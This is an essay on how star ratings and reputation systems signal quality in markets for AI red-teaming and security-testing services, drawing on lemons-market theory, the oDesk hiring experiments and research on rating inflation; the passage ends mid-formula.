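# Reputation systems as quality signals for AI security and evaluation services

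## What buyers of AI security testing can and cannot observe

An AI evaluation service is paid work in which outside testers examine an AI system's security, safety or capabilities and report the results. Much of this work is red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, with the owner's permission. A reputation system collects and publishes feedback on a platform's past transactions, such as the star ratings on freelance marketplaces. Ratings help most when customers can see whether a job was done well. Buyers of security testing often cannot tell, because a short list of flaws could come from a sound system or a lazy tester.

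### What the buyer pays for

Suppose a company is about to launch a customer-support chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). The chatbot can read customers' files and issue refunds, so the company wants someone to attack it before launch. One common attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a message or document that the chatbot will read, and the model follows them instead of its owner's. Another is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer has forbidden.

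HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* describes one such engagement. HackerOne, which matches organisations with independent security researchers, spends about a week agreeing with the client which models and connected systems the testers may touch. In a workshop, they turn the client's worst fears into concrete objectives. HackerOne picks researchers from a pool of over a thousand, and they attack the systems for 15 or 30 days. About a week later, the client gets a report of the failures, with advice on fixing them. The researchers can retest some fixes quickly, but many safety flaws need more than a simple code fix, and the owner may, for example, have to retrain the model. HackerOne suggests paying researchers at least $200 for a minor flaw, $3,000 for a critical one, and $7,000 for a critical one in a system that others have already tested thoroughly.

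The company can also buy testing elsewhere. On the freelance marketplace Contra, Atul Chaudhari's *LLM Security & Prompt Injection Audit* starts at $1,800 for a week's work, and Aaron House's *AI Guardrail & Adversarial Reliability Assessment* starts at $2,500 for four days. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for each flaw they find and can prove. OpenAI (2026) opened a public one for safety problems in March, and IBM has its Granite models stress-tested through HackerOne, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*. Specialist security firms also sell assessments, such as TrustedSec's mostly manual *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*. Accounting firms sell assurance reports on a company's controls, and non-profit evaluators such as METR test the most advanced models by arrangement with the companies that build them. Forrester's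 *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* put 2025 prices for commercial AI red teaming at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the whole system.

Sellers' descriptions of their tests vary much less than their prices. At the bottom of the range, Fiverr's *I will test your chatbot or ai app for prompt injection* offered a $100 scan with more than 500 automated probes for injection, jailbreaks and data theft, and a PDF report in 24 hours. Zen C promises in another Fiverr listing, *I will perform llm red teaming prompt injection testing*, to cover the Top 10 risks for LLM applications published by OWASP, a security non-profit. The consultancy Kroll uses the same list as the baseline for its *AI security testing*. When OWASP released a buyer's guide, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, Help Net Security's *Picking an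 AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reported that many buyers struggle to tell real testing from a packaged set of jailbreak prompts.

### Few ratings on Fiverr and Upwork

Buyers will find very few star ratings for AI security testing. In a small sample of eight Fiverr listings for AI red teaming or LLM security testing in mid-2026, one had eight reviews, three came from sellers with a single review, and four showed no rating.

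Boaz K, the seller with eight reviews, scores 4.7 for red teaming chatbots in *Manual Red Teaming and Expert Data Annotation*. The score at the top of the profile is higher, at 4.9 from 80 reviews, but it pools all of the seller's work, including building web apps. Pooling matters because skill in one kind of testing may not carry over to another. Graham Turner reported in the technology news site DIGIT that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had warned that testers without experience of industrial systems could overlook flaws specific to those systems. The same presumably applies to a web tester who takes on a language model.

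The single reviews also contain little detail. On the Fiverr listing *I will perform llm pentesting, ai chatbot security testing, and prompt injection*, a client who paid between $100 and $200 gave five stars and praised "a great report". On another, *I will perform advanced llm security testing on your ai or chatbot*, a client who paid less than $100 gave four stars and praised the tester's speed. Neither client mentioned what the tester found. Josh Tillery's listing, *I will test your ai application for security vulnerabilities*, has one review and includes the promise "If your app has a weakness, I'll find it", which no client is in a position to check.

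Upwork gives buyers even less information about AI testing. Its *Hire the Best Penetration Testers* page lists six people who do the same kind of work on ordinary computer systems. Two of them mention AI or LLM testing, each as one item in a long list. Upwork has no evident equivalent page for AI red teamers. Ordinary penetration testing looks like a mature trade by comparison. Upwork's *Find the Best Penetration Testing Jobs* counted 259 open jobs, and Freelancer.com's *Penetration Testing Jobs* reports an average rating of 4.94 stars for its testers over 11,838 reviews.

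Many people seem willing to do AI security testing. OpenTrain AI's *Hire AI Red Teamers and Safety SMEs at Scale* advertises more than 100,000 "pre-vetted" specialists, by the company's own count. Track records are scarce, partly because platforms do not record work done elsewhere. Upwork's *Hire the Best Network Pentesters* includes a consultant who has over 25 years in the field, some of it for Fortune 100 companies, but whose listing shows only six jobs.

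### Why hidden quality drives good testers out

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain the danger when buyers cannot observe quality. As *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) restates the argument, buyers would pay more for a good car than for a bad one, but both sell at the same price if buyers cannot tell them apart. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, which leaves the bad ones. Economists call this adverse selection.

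In a hypothetical red-teaming market, a careful engagement costs the tester $40,000 and is worth $60,000 to the client, while a superficial one costs $5,000 and is worth $10,000. If half of the testers are careful and clients can't tell which half, a client will pay at most the average value, $35,000. Careful testers would lose $5,000 on every job at that price, so they leave. Clients who realise this will then pay no more than $10,000. Careful testers survive only if they make up at least 60% of the market, the share at which the average value covers their costs.

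*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experimental lemons market in which the goods were AI systems. Participants gained from choosing a good system and lost from choosing a bad one. When the experimenters disclosed nothing, participants had to learn about quality from the outcomes of repeated trials. A company that commissions one red-teaming engagement a year gets very few trials, and it may never learn the outcome of any of them.

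### The part of the job that nobody sees

Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) separated search qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer learns through use. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge at reasonable cost even after use. A credence service is one where credence qualities matter most.

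A red-teaming job mixes all of these. The client knows the price and the promised delivery date before signing. During the job, the client learns whether the tester answers messages, and at the end, whether the report arrived on time and whether the developers can follow it. The client can also check each flaw in the report by repeating the attack, though this takes more patience than with ordinary software because, as Forrester points out, a prompt can succeed today and fail tomorrow. The client can't tell what share of the serious flaws the tester missed, because the client doesn't know how many there were.

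Even diligent testers can miss things. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares AI testing to a bank that hires a team to break in. Lockpicks let the team test the doors, but they may look suspicious to the staff the team also hopes to fool. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the bank ends up with a false sense of security. In a case from SRLabs, the German firm behind *AI security*, developers had left a debugging mode switched on in an AI assistant's live system. It led the testers to administrative credentials and then to the identity tokens the assistant held, so they never needed to attack the model. A tester who only typed clever prompts into the chat window could have missed this route and still delivered a well-presented report.

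A buyer learns least from a clean report, one that finds no serious flaw, because it looks the same whether the tester was good or weak. Suppose half of all systems have such a flaw, and a good tester finds it 80% of the time and a weak one 20%. A clean report from the good tester lowers the chance that the system is flawed from 50% to about 17%, while one from the weak tester lowers it only to about 44%.

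Buyers can't reliably judge the quality of a test by what happens afterwards. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* likens a penetration test to a doctor's health check, and guidance that Cybertzar republished describes one as a snapshot of the system on the day. If an attacker gets in eight months later, the tester can say, often truthfully, that the system has changed since the test.

Freelance platforms collect ratings within weeks of a job's end. Fiverr gives clients 14 days after an order to leave a public review, or 30 days for programming work, and asks about the quality of the delivery, what the freelancer was like to work with, and value for money. Upwork's *Leave Feedback on a Contract* describes a single public rating from one to five stars, also with a 14-day limit. Upwork also publishes a Job Success Score, which it defines as a measure of clients' satisfaction with the work, but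 a client can be entirely satisfied with a tester who missed the worst flaw in the system.

Proof of effort, such as a log of every attack, would help a client catch a tester who did nothing, but it would not show whether 500 probes were enough or whether they were the right ones. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated credence markets in which LLM agents played both customers and experts. In one version, customers could verify which treatment they had received but not which one they had needed, and none ever went to an expert. The experts mostly set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable for them, so customers expected a 50% chance of getting too little. Simulated customers are weak evidence about real ones, but earlier experiments cited in the paper also found that verification often fails to keep such markets going.

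### How reputation can inform and discipline

If some testers are better than others at finding flaws, and past clients noticed, their feedback can inform the next client about ability. Reputation can also discourage a capable seller from skimping on the work. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). When a seller charges more than the work costs, skimping saves money once, but buyers leave when they find out, and the seller loses the margin on every later job. Carl Shapiro, in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), treated that margin as the return on an investment. New sellers have to accept low prices while buyers are still learning how good they are, and they earn the money back later.

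Hopes for outside AI auditing rest partly on this mechanism. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) looked to independent auditors "with strong reputational and professional incentives for truthfulness". How strong those incentives are depends on how often anyone catches a bad audit. Let *m* be the margin on each job, *s* the saving from skimping on one job, *r* the interest rate from one job to the next, and *d* the probability that skimping comes to light and ends the seller's trade. Honest work pays if

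$$\frac{d \times m}{r} \geq s$$

If a tester earns a margin of $5,000 on one job a year and the interest rate is 10%, all future margins together are worth $50,000 today. A tester who could save $20,000 by skimping will stay honest if clients always find out. If they find out one time in five, the expected loss is only $10,000, so skimping is profitable. The break-even value of *d*, the chance that clients find out, is 40%. Klein and Leffler considered goods whose quality buyers discover after purchase, where *d* is high, but it may be very low for flaws that a tester missed.

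### How much one rating should change a buyer's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the informing side. In odds form it reads:

$$\text{odds after the signal} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{good provider})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{bad provider})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a good provider produces the signal than a bad one. A signal with a ratio of 1 doesn't help the buyer distinguish between them. "Good" here must mean good at finding serious flaws, because that is what the buyer cares about.

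Suppose good providers earn top marks 60% of the time and bad ones 20%. The likelihood ratio of a top mark is then 3. A client who began at even odds moves to 3 to 1, a 75% chance that the provider is good. If only one provider in five is good, the odds begin at 1 to 4 and the same top mark raises them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. Two top marks raise even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%, as long as the two clients who gave them judged independently.

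All of this depends on the gap between 60% and 20%. Suppose clients mostly reward punctuality and politeness, and bad providers are nearly as punctual and polite as good ones. Good providers might then earn top marks 95% of the time and bad ones 90%. The ratio drops to about 1.06, and one top mark moves the client from 50% to 51%. Ten top marks in a row bring it to 63%, less than a single one did in the first case. So counting top marks is of limited use to a buyer who doesn't know what earlier clients could see.

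### What makes a new service harder to judge

A service counts as novel here if providers have done few jobs, buyers and sellers have not agreed on a standard, and the methods go out of date within months. AI red teaming meets all three conditions, though the third is a matter of degree.

The Fiverr listings show a shortage of past jobs, which is hard to fix because sellers need ratings to win the jobs that would earn them ratings. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a similar problem in networks where AI agents advertise their abilities to one another. It calls starting without any evaluation history a "chicken-and-egg problem" that its design eases but does not remove, and warns that reputation can entrench those who already have it.

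Standards for AI security testing have been slow to develop. In 2020 *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* stated that nobody had yet established techniques and best practices for auditing AI systems. In 2026 OWASP still described its standardised red-teaming method as a future project, and Kroll describes the OWASP list as new and likely to keep changing. Ordinary penetration testing is further along. In the UK, the NCSC sets standards for testing government systems and critical infrastructure through a scheme called CHECK. For AI, there is no agreement on who should do the testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* found proposals in 2026 for competing private assessors, a single testing body, a government approval office and outside testers who work inside AI companies. Until a standard defines what a red-teaming job includes, buyers who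 leave five-star reviews may be rating quite different services.

The results of any security test can go out of date. Digital NSW's *Test and verify security*, from the government of New South Wales in Australia, tells agencies to keep testing because secure technology can become insecure as soon as someone publishes a new vulnerability. In AI, testers' skills also go out of date as companies move from chatbots that only answer questions to agents that use software tools and keep memories between sessions. Ratings are slow to reflect these changes. Fiverr's public ratings cover the past two years, while Upwork computes its Job Success Score over the last 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best result. A tester who did excellent work on simple chatbots eighteen months ago can therefore keep a high score without having learned to attack agents since.

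## Starting without ratings: the hiring experiments on oDesk and after

Economists call the difficulty of winning a first job without ratings the cold start, and nearly every seller of AI red teaming now faces it. The best evidence on how much it harms sellers comes from data entry, a far simpler trade where researchers could hire hundreds of people at random and track what happened to them.

### A random first job

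The main experiment, reported in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (Pallais, 2014), took place on oDesk, the freelance marketplace that later became Upwork. Pallais invited almost 10,000 low-wage data-entry workers to apply for a job copying census records from a PDF into a spreadsheet, and 3,767 applied at $3 an hour or less. Pallais hired 952 of them at random, for up to ten hours each, and left the other 2,815 as a control group. About three-quarters of those hired had never had a job on oDesk.

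Workers who did the job received a public rating from one to five. Pallais calculated it from their speed, error rate, punctuality and attention to instructions, then scaled the scores to match the platform's usual generous ratings. Half of the hired workers were eligible only for a coarse evaluation, which added a line saying it had been a pleasure to work with them. The other half could get a detailed evaluation, which also stated whether they had met the deadline and followed the instructions, and how they ranked for speed and accuracy. The university's ethics committee allowed detailed comments only for workers who scored four or more, so about two-thirds of this group received them.

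The table shows how the groups did over the next two months. Average earnings include people who found no work.

| | Control group | Coarse evaluation | Detailed evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers: found any job | 12% | 30% | 30% |
| Newcomers: hourly wage asked | $2.03 | $2.25 | $2.31 |
| Newcomers: average earnings | $10 | $27 | $30 |
| Experienced: found any job | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Experienced: hourly wage asked | $2.38 | $2.32 | $2.68 |
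| Experienced: average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

One job with a bland comment nearly tripled newcomers' earnings. It had no measurable effect for experienced workers, whom employers could already judge from earlier jobs. Detailed comments helped experienced workers a great deal but gave newcomers no clear extra benefit. Pallais suggests that experienced workers may have been closer to the borderline for being hired, so a few more facts could change an employer's decision. The gains lasted, with the effect on earnings across everyone hired growing from about $20 after two months to about $66 after six.

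The timing suggests that the ratings caused this. Other employers could see immediately that Pallais had hired a worker, but the rating appeared only nine to eleven days later. The hired workers won no more outside work than the control group during the week of the job, but significantly more in the week after the ratings appeared.

Employers paid attention to only one fact in the detailed comments, whether the worker had met the deadline. Among workers rated four or five, publishing that they had missed a deadline cut their earnings over the next two months by about $35, while publishing that they had met one raised earnings by about $24. Publishing a poor rank for speed or accuracy did not detectably reduce earnings. The layout may explain this, because the deadline came first and most profiles cut the comment off before the ranks. The result is still awkward for AI security, where punctuality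 is one of the few things every client can observe.

### Who pays to find out

An employer who tries a newcomer spends time explaining the job and may get back something useless. Of the workers who returned the census file, 30% had entered more than a third of the cells incorrectly. If the newcomer turns out to be good, the public rating lets that worker charge more, and later employers can hire with less risk. The first employer gets little of this benefit, especially on a platform where more than half of employers only ever posted one job. Economists call a benefit that goes to people outside the deal an externality, and people usually do too little of whatever produces such a benefit.

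In Pallais's model, employers start with an estimate *a*₀ of what a newcomer's work is worth, and *c* is the cost of hiring for an employer who is only just willing to hire. Employers turn the newcomer down if *a*₀ is less than *c*. For the market as a whole, hiring is worthwhile whenever

$$(a_0 - c) + \beta \times P(a_1 \geq c) \times E[a_1 - c \mid a_1 \geq c] \geq 0$$

Here *a*₁ is the employers' estimate after the first rating, and *β* is the weight on the future. The first term is the gain or loss on the first job. The rest is the chance that the newcomer proves good enough to hire again, multiplied by the average gain when that happens.

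Suppose a client expects to lose $2,000 by giving a red-teaming job to an unknown tester. There is a 30% chance that the tester proves good, in which case the later jobs are worth $10,000 in today's money. The expected benefit is $3,000, so the trial is worth its $2,000 cost. But that benefit goes to the tester and to later clients, so no client wants to hire the tester first.

Pallais also estimated whether the experiment's benefits exceeded its costs. Over six months, the extra employment brought workers about $52,000 and employers about $2,800. Pallais subtracted the value of everyone's time, including the hours spent on the experimental jobs, whose output nobody used. The middle estimate was a net gain of about $20,700, with a range of $2,700 to $37,700. These figures are less reliable than the ones in the table because they come from comparing 74 job categories that the experiment affected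 to different degrees, and Pallais did not assign those categories at random.

### Why newcomers don't simply charge less

A newcomer could compensate the first employer by charging less. In Pallais's model this fails because some newcomers would have to accept a negative wage, which oDesk did not allow. Most freelancers seem able to offer a discount without going that low. Stanton and Thomas (2025) found in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* that wages include a sizeable markup over workers' costs, even though job seekers far outnumber jobs, because searching takes employers time and effort and workers are not interchangeable.

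Yet few newcomers use that room. In *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025) found that only 17% of inexperienced applicants for data-entry jobs on a large freelance platform bid below the employer's posted budget. Of the 481 newcomers they surveyed, 44% agreed that a client may take a new freelancer's low price as a sign of low quality.

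To test whether employers think this way, Ahmed and colleagues sent four applications to each of 703 jobs, two from profiles with no history and two from profiles with a history the researchers had built up. In each pair, one application chosen at random asked for the full budget and the other asked for 80% of it. The discount raised the share of newcomers' applications that employers opened from 4.6% to 9.4%. It also raised the share that led an employer to get in touch from 3.4% to 5.3%, which matched the rate for veterans who asked for the full budget. The discount made little difference for veterans. The researchers roughly estimate that a newcomer who sends 120 applications in a year would earn $596 by always offering the discount and $297 by never offering it, assuming that every contact leads to a job.

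The second experiment tested whether changing newcomers' beliefs would change their bids. Ahmed and colleagues hired the 481 newcomers for a data-entry task and privately told a random half how they ranked for accuracy, speed and following instructions. Before this feedback, fewer than 3% knew where they stood on all three measures. A few days later, the researchers pointed everyone to a new job from another employer and told a separately chosen random half that this employer would not judge newcomers' quality by their price. Among applicants who got neither message, 5.5% bid below the budget. The share was 14.4% with the ranking alone, 20.5% with the message about the employer alone, and 19% with both. The ranking's effect was almost entirely on the better performers, 21% of whom bid below the budget, compared with 5% of the weaker ones.

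In a simulation of learning from experience, a perfectly rational newcomer with moderately pessimistic beliefs needed about 200 applications, and about $290 in fees, to become reasonably confident that discounts work.

It would be a mistake to tell every new red teamer to cut prices on this evidence. Ahmed and colleagues build on a model by the economist Jean Tirole in which a good newcomer can use a low first price to signal quality, provided that

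$$\beta(w - c_H) \geq c_H - c_L$$

where *w* is the full price, and *c*_H and *c*_L are what a good and a weak worker give up by taking the job. The good worker bids *c*_L, loses the difference on the first job and earns it back later at full price. The weak worker has no reason to copy this, because a bad review will end the career before any full-price work arrives. So the signal depends on the review being accurate. If clients give five stars to weak testers as readily as to good ones, a weak tester can also expect to earn the discount back, and usually has lower costs to cover. A very cheap red-teaming offer could then come from a skilled newcomer who is investing in a record or from somebody who runs an automated scan, and the client can't tell which from the price.

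### Sharing the cost of the first review

In programming work, newcomers do seem to invest in this way. Cui's *Bidding for Reputation* (2025) studied about 2.7 million bids for 83,000 PHP programming jobs on Freelancer.com in 2018. New workers bid low at first and raised their bids after good reviews. This doesn't quite contradict the data-entry results, because Cui followed workers over time and measured bids against a job's minimum budget, while Ahmed and colleagues counted bids below the full budget.

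Cui then estimated a model in which workers consider future jobs when they bid, and compared it with one in which they consider only the current job. Considering future jobs raised the number of workers with reviews by 52% and quadrupled the number of matches between workers and employers. Even so, workers invested less than would have been best for the market. In one example, a worker kept 35% of the value of a first review and future employers got the other 65%. Pallais had attributed the shortage of first jobs to the wage floor, but in Cui's model the shortage arises without one, because workers don't receive the full benefit of their reputation.

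A platform can make up part of the difference, since it earns commission on the later jobs. Cui estimated that the best subsidy for hiring unreviewed workers, 30%, would raise the total gains from trade by 22%. A 20% subsidy would maximize the platform's own profit and still achieve four-fifths of that improvement. Freelance platforms that want a market in AI red teaming therefore have a commercial reason to subsidize some first jobs, if the reviews from those jobs are informative.

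### Borrowing someone else's reputation

Freelancers without ratings can also start by joining someone with an established reputation. On oDesk, successful freelancers founded small agencies and brought in newcomers, often people they knew from the same city or university. The newcomer's profile displayed the agency's name and average rating. In *Landing the first job* (2016), Stanton and Thomas studied these agencies as guarantors of quality.

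Agency members had a much easier start. In an earlier version of the paper, Stanton and Thomas report that 27% of members found at least one job, compared with 10% of other newcomers. After adjustment for differences in their profiles, members were still at least 75% more likely to find work, and their first hourly wage was about 20% higher. Agencies might have picked people whom employers liked anyway, so Stanton and Thomas also looked at workers who joined an agency while searching for a first job. In the few days around the switch, these workers' asking wages rose by 7% to 9%, and they found work after fewer applications than non-members.

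The advantage faded once non-members had good ratings of their own, as one would expect if the agency's name mainly supplied missing information. Agencies were also most common where quality was hardest to check, accounting for 49% of newcomers in technical work such as programming but 18% in work such as data entry.

An agency has reason to admit members carefully, because every member's feedback permanently counts towards its collective score. Agencies that received bad feedback were more likely to stop taking on members. AI security already has similar organisations, such as consultancies that assign junior staff to jobs under the firm's name, and HackerOne when it picks researchers for a client. A senior tester can read a junior's notes and see which attacks the junior never tried, which few clients could do. But an agency in this field has less to fear from careless work than a programming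 agency, whose clients usually find out at the end whether the software works.

### How far should a record in related work count?

Many people who offer AI red teaming have a record in something else, usually ordinary penetration testing or machine learning. Buyers give some credit for ratings from elsewhere. In an online experiment with 239 participants, Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner (*The duality of reputation portability*, 2024) found that ratings imported from another platform increased demand for a worker, though by less than ratings earned on the site itself.

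The right amount of credit depends on how closely the two kinds of work are related. Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016), in *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, assumed each oDesk worker had a separate, hidden quality in each category of work. They estimated it from the worker's own ratings in different categories and from the ratings of people with similar histories. On more than a million completed tasks, their models predicted performance up to 25% more accurately than simpler methods based on feedback. They concluded that a platform should show a different score depending on the job the worker is applying for.

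This would improve on pooled scores like the 4.9 at the top of Boaz K's Fiverr profile. It can't yet do much for AI red teaming, because it requires data on people with ratings in both categories, and there are hardly any. It also measures performance by clients' feedback, so it would not account for anything clients failed to notice.

A buyer can make a rough version of the same calculation. Suppose half of penetration testers are good at their usual work, and a good one is four times as likely as a weak one to have an excellent record. Such a record raises the chance that the tester is good at penetration testing from 50% to 80%. Suppose also that 60% of good penetration testers are good at attacking AI systems, compared with 30% of weak ones. The record then raises the chance that the tester is good at attacking AI systems from 45% to 54%. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.4 for this work,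 compared with 4 for penetration testing. The result depends heavily on the 60% and 30% figures, which nobody has measured.

How much a tester's past record should count surely depends on the job. If an AI assistant holds credentials and can reach a payment system, much of the danger lies in ordinary software, as in the SRLabs case, so a penetration tester's record should count for a lot. It should count for less when the client wants to know whether a model will give dangerous advice after a long and manipulative conversation. Experience in machine learning may help a tester understand why an attack works or estimate how often it succeeds, but building models and attacking them take different skills. A sensible buyer would ask which past jobs resembled the riskiest part of the system and mostly ignore the total number of stars.

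### When anyone can write a good proposal

Newcomers also used to be able to stand out by writing a careful application. Doing so took time, so employers could take it as a sign that the candidate was serious. This mattered because employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Anaïs Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

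*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely applications for coding jobs on that platform matched the job description. Before LLMs came into wide use, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

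Galdin and Silbert used their data from before LLMs to simulate a market in which written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Star ratings could not replace the lost information, because visible traits, including reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. The model estimates ability largely from how people applied and bid, so the 3% figure doesn't prove that ratings are useless. But it does suggest that employers had learned something from applications that they couldn't learn from profiles.

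Other studies also find that AI helps weak writers most. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the Freelancer.com tool improved cover letters and raised the chance of hearing back from an employer. Writing improved most among people who had written poorly before. *Labor market signals* (2026), however, found that better letters did not bring more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on excellent letters written by people.

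The loss is serious for a new AI red teamer. An LLM can write a plausible test plan for the client's chatbot in seconds, including the OWASP Top 10, and can write a sample report almost as easily. Better evidence would be something the client can check, such as a working attack on a demonstration system or results from a proficiency test with flaws planted by the examiner.

### What changes when the work is hard to check

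Pallais chose a task with objective measures of performance, as did Ahmed and colleagues, who compared each worker's entries with a version professionals had prepared in advance. They note that more skilled freelancers may be able to show employers samples of their work, which would make it easier to start without ratings. Security testers are less able to do this because a report on a real client's weaknesses is usually confidential.

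The larger difference is in how much a first job reveals. In Pallais's model, employers combine what they expected of a worker with what the rating tells them, and the weight they put on the rating is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_M^2}$$

where *σ*²_a measures how uncertain they are about the worker's ability and *σ*²_M measures the random error in the rating. If the two are equal, the rating gets half the weight. If the error is nine times as large, it gets a tenth. In red teaming, where missed flaws stay hidden, the error is probably large, so a subsidised first job would buy much less information than it did on oDesk. Collecting more ratings would help only if the errors were random, and not if every client rewards politeness.

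A failed trial also does more harm in AI testing than it did on oDesk, where an employer could hire a data-entry worker with a click and dismiss the person just as easily. A company that lets an unknown tester work on a chatbot with access to customers' files risks a leak, and it may launch an unsafe product because it relied on a poor report. These risks may be too great even if the newcomer works for free.

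Clients could reduce both problems by giving the newcomer a copy of the system with invented customer records and hiring an established tester to examine the same copy separately. If the established tester finds six serious flaws and the newcomer finds four of them, the client can describe in a review what the newcomer missed. But the client pays for two tests, and later clients will get much of the benefit.

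## Rating inflation on freelance platforms

Penetration testers on Freelancer.com average 4.94 stars. If clients give whole stars, at least 94% of the testers' reviews must be five stars. Nearly all of these testers may do superb work, or clients may be giving five stars for ordinary work. Economists call it rating inflation when average ratings rise because raters have lowered their standards rather than because the work has improved.

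### From 3.74 stars to 4.85

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose over time in all five online marketplaces they examined. They had detailed transaction data for one, a large freelance marketplace that other researchers identify as oDesk, and their published summary attributes "much of" the increase there to inflation. The detailed figures below come from their 2020 working paper of the same title.

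The average rating on the freelance marketplace rose from 3.74 out of five at the start of 2007 to 4.85 by May 2016. The share of contracts that ended with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%, and ratings of three stars or less almost disappeared. The other four marketplaces were a competing freelance platform, a home-sharing site, a site for short-term rentals of a durable good, and a service that assigns a nearby provider to each customer. They have little in common except that people rate other people and the ratings affect who gets business later.

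The freelance marketplace already had a safeguard against retaliatory ratings. Each side had 14 days to leave feedback and couldn't see the other's rating before submitting its own. Employers scored workers on six criteria. Skills and quality of work counted for 20% each, and availability, punctuality, communication and cooperation for 15% each. If a red teamer were rated this way, 60% of the score would depend on criteria not directly related to finding flaws.

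### Separating better work from lower standards

Ratings can rise without inflation, for example if a platform gets better at matching workers with jobs or if weak workers leave. Filippas and colleagues could not measure every such improvement, so they compared the ratings with a second measure of employers' satisfaction that was less prone to inflation.

The researchers used the written comments that employers left with their star ratings. A critical comment harms a worker less than a low rating does, because comments are harder to compare across workers and the marketplace did not display them on the profile page that employers see first. The researchers trained a statistical model on comments from a short early period to predict the star rating from the wording. They then applied it to later comments to estimate how many stars an employer from the early period would have given with the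 same comment.

Actual ratings rose 0.90 stars, from 3.96 at the beginning of 2006 to 4.86 at the beginning of 2016, while the ratings predicted from the comments rose only 0.29 stars, to 4.25. Warmer comments account for about a third of the rise, and Filippas and colleagues attribute the other 67.7% to inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" also gave higher ratings over time, averaging 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

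One weakness of the method is that comments can inflate too. One employer described a job as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". If employers have become more generous in their comments as well as their star ratings, the true share of inflation is higher than 67.7%. It could be lower if satisfied employers began to write blander comments, though the researchers got similar results when they trained the model on other periods.

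Filippas, Horton and Golden's estimates have changed considerably, however. In the 2017 version of their paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run*, they attributed 35–45% or more of the increase in ratings to inflation. Lower standards probably explain a large part of the increase, perhaps between a third and two-thirds, but it seems safest not to rely on any one percentage.

### What employers said in private

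For a time, the marketplace also asked employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. The table, from the 2020 working paper, compares these private answers with the public ratings the same employers gave.

| Would hire again (private answer) | Share of employers | Of these, gave a public rating above 4.75 stars |
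|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

About 15% of employers privately said they were unhappy, while fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer during the same period. Of those who would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% still gave at least four stars. Almost no employers praised a worker privately but not publicly.

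In June 2014 the marketplace replaced the question with a 0-to-10 scale for how likely the employer was to recommend the worker. Over the next nine months, these private scores fell, apparently because employers were becoming less satisfied, yet the public ratings for the same contracts rose slightly.

In March 2015 the marketplace announced that it would turn the private scores into a new public score on each worker's profile. This created a natural experiment, a change that researchers can study as if they had arranged it. To protect employers, the marketplace updated the public score only after five new private ratings, so workers usually could not tell which employer had given which rating. Employers who feared only a worker's anger therefore had no new reason to rate generously.

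Private scores began to rise almost immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Across about 900,000 contracts, the gap between actual private scores and those predicted from comments widened by 0.13 points. In the researchers' preferred analysis, the gap jumped by 0.07 points and then grew by another 0.01 each month. These changes are small (0.13 points is about 8% of a standard deviation), but the public star ratings had also inflated gradually, over a much longer period.

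Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers mostly don't want to hurt the worker's prospects. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that workers started asking for better private scores once those scores mattered. In a survey reported in the 2017 version, 20% of employers on the platform had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but in either case employers became less candid once their answers had consequences.

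### Why a bad rating becomes harder to give

The researchers' model starts with a worker who has done a poor job. An honest bad rating would reduce what later employers are willing to pay this worker by an amount Δ*w*. The employer who gives the rating feels a fraction *c* of that loss, whether as guilt or as the nuisance of a complaint. Honesty also brings the employer some benefit *b*, such as the satisfaction of warning others. The employer gives a good rating for bad work if

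$$b \leq c \times \Delta w$$

How much a bad rating hurts depends on how honest other employers are. Let *p* be the share who report bad work truthfully, *θ* the share of workers who are good, *q*_H and *q*_L the chances that a good and a bad worker will do a job well, and *k* the overall chance that a job goes badly. Then

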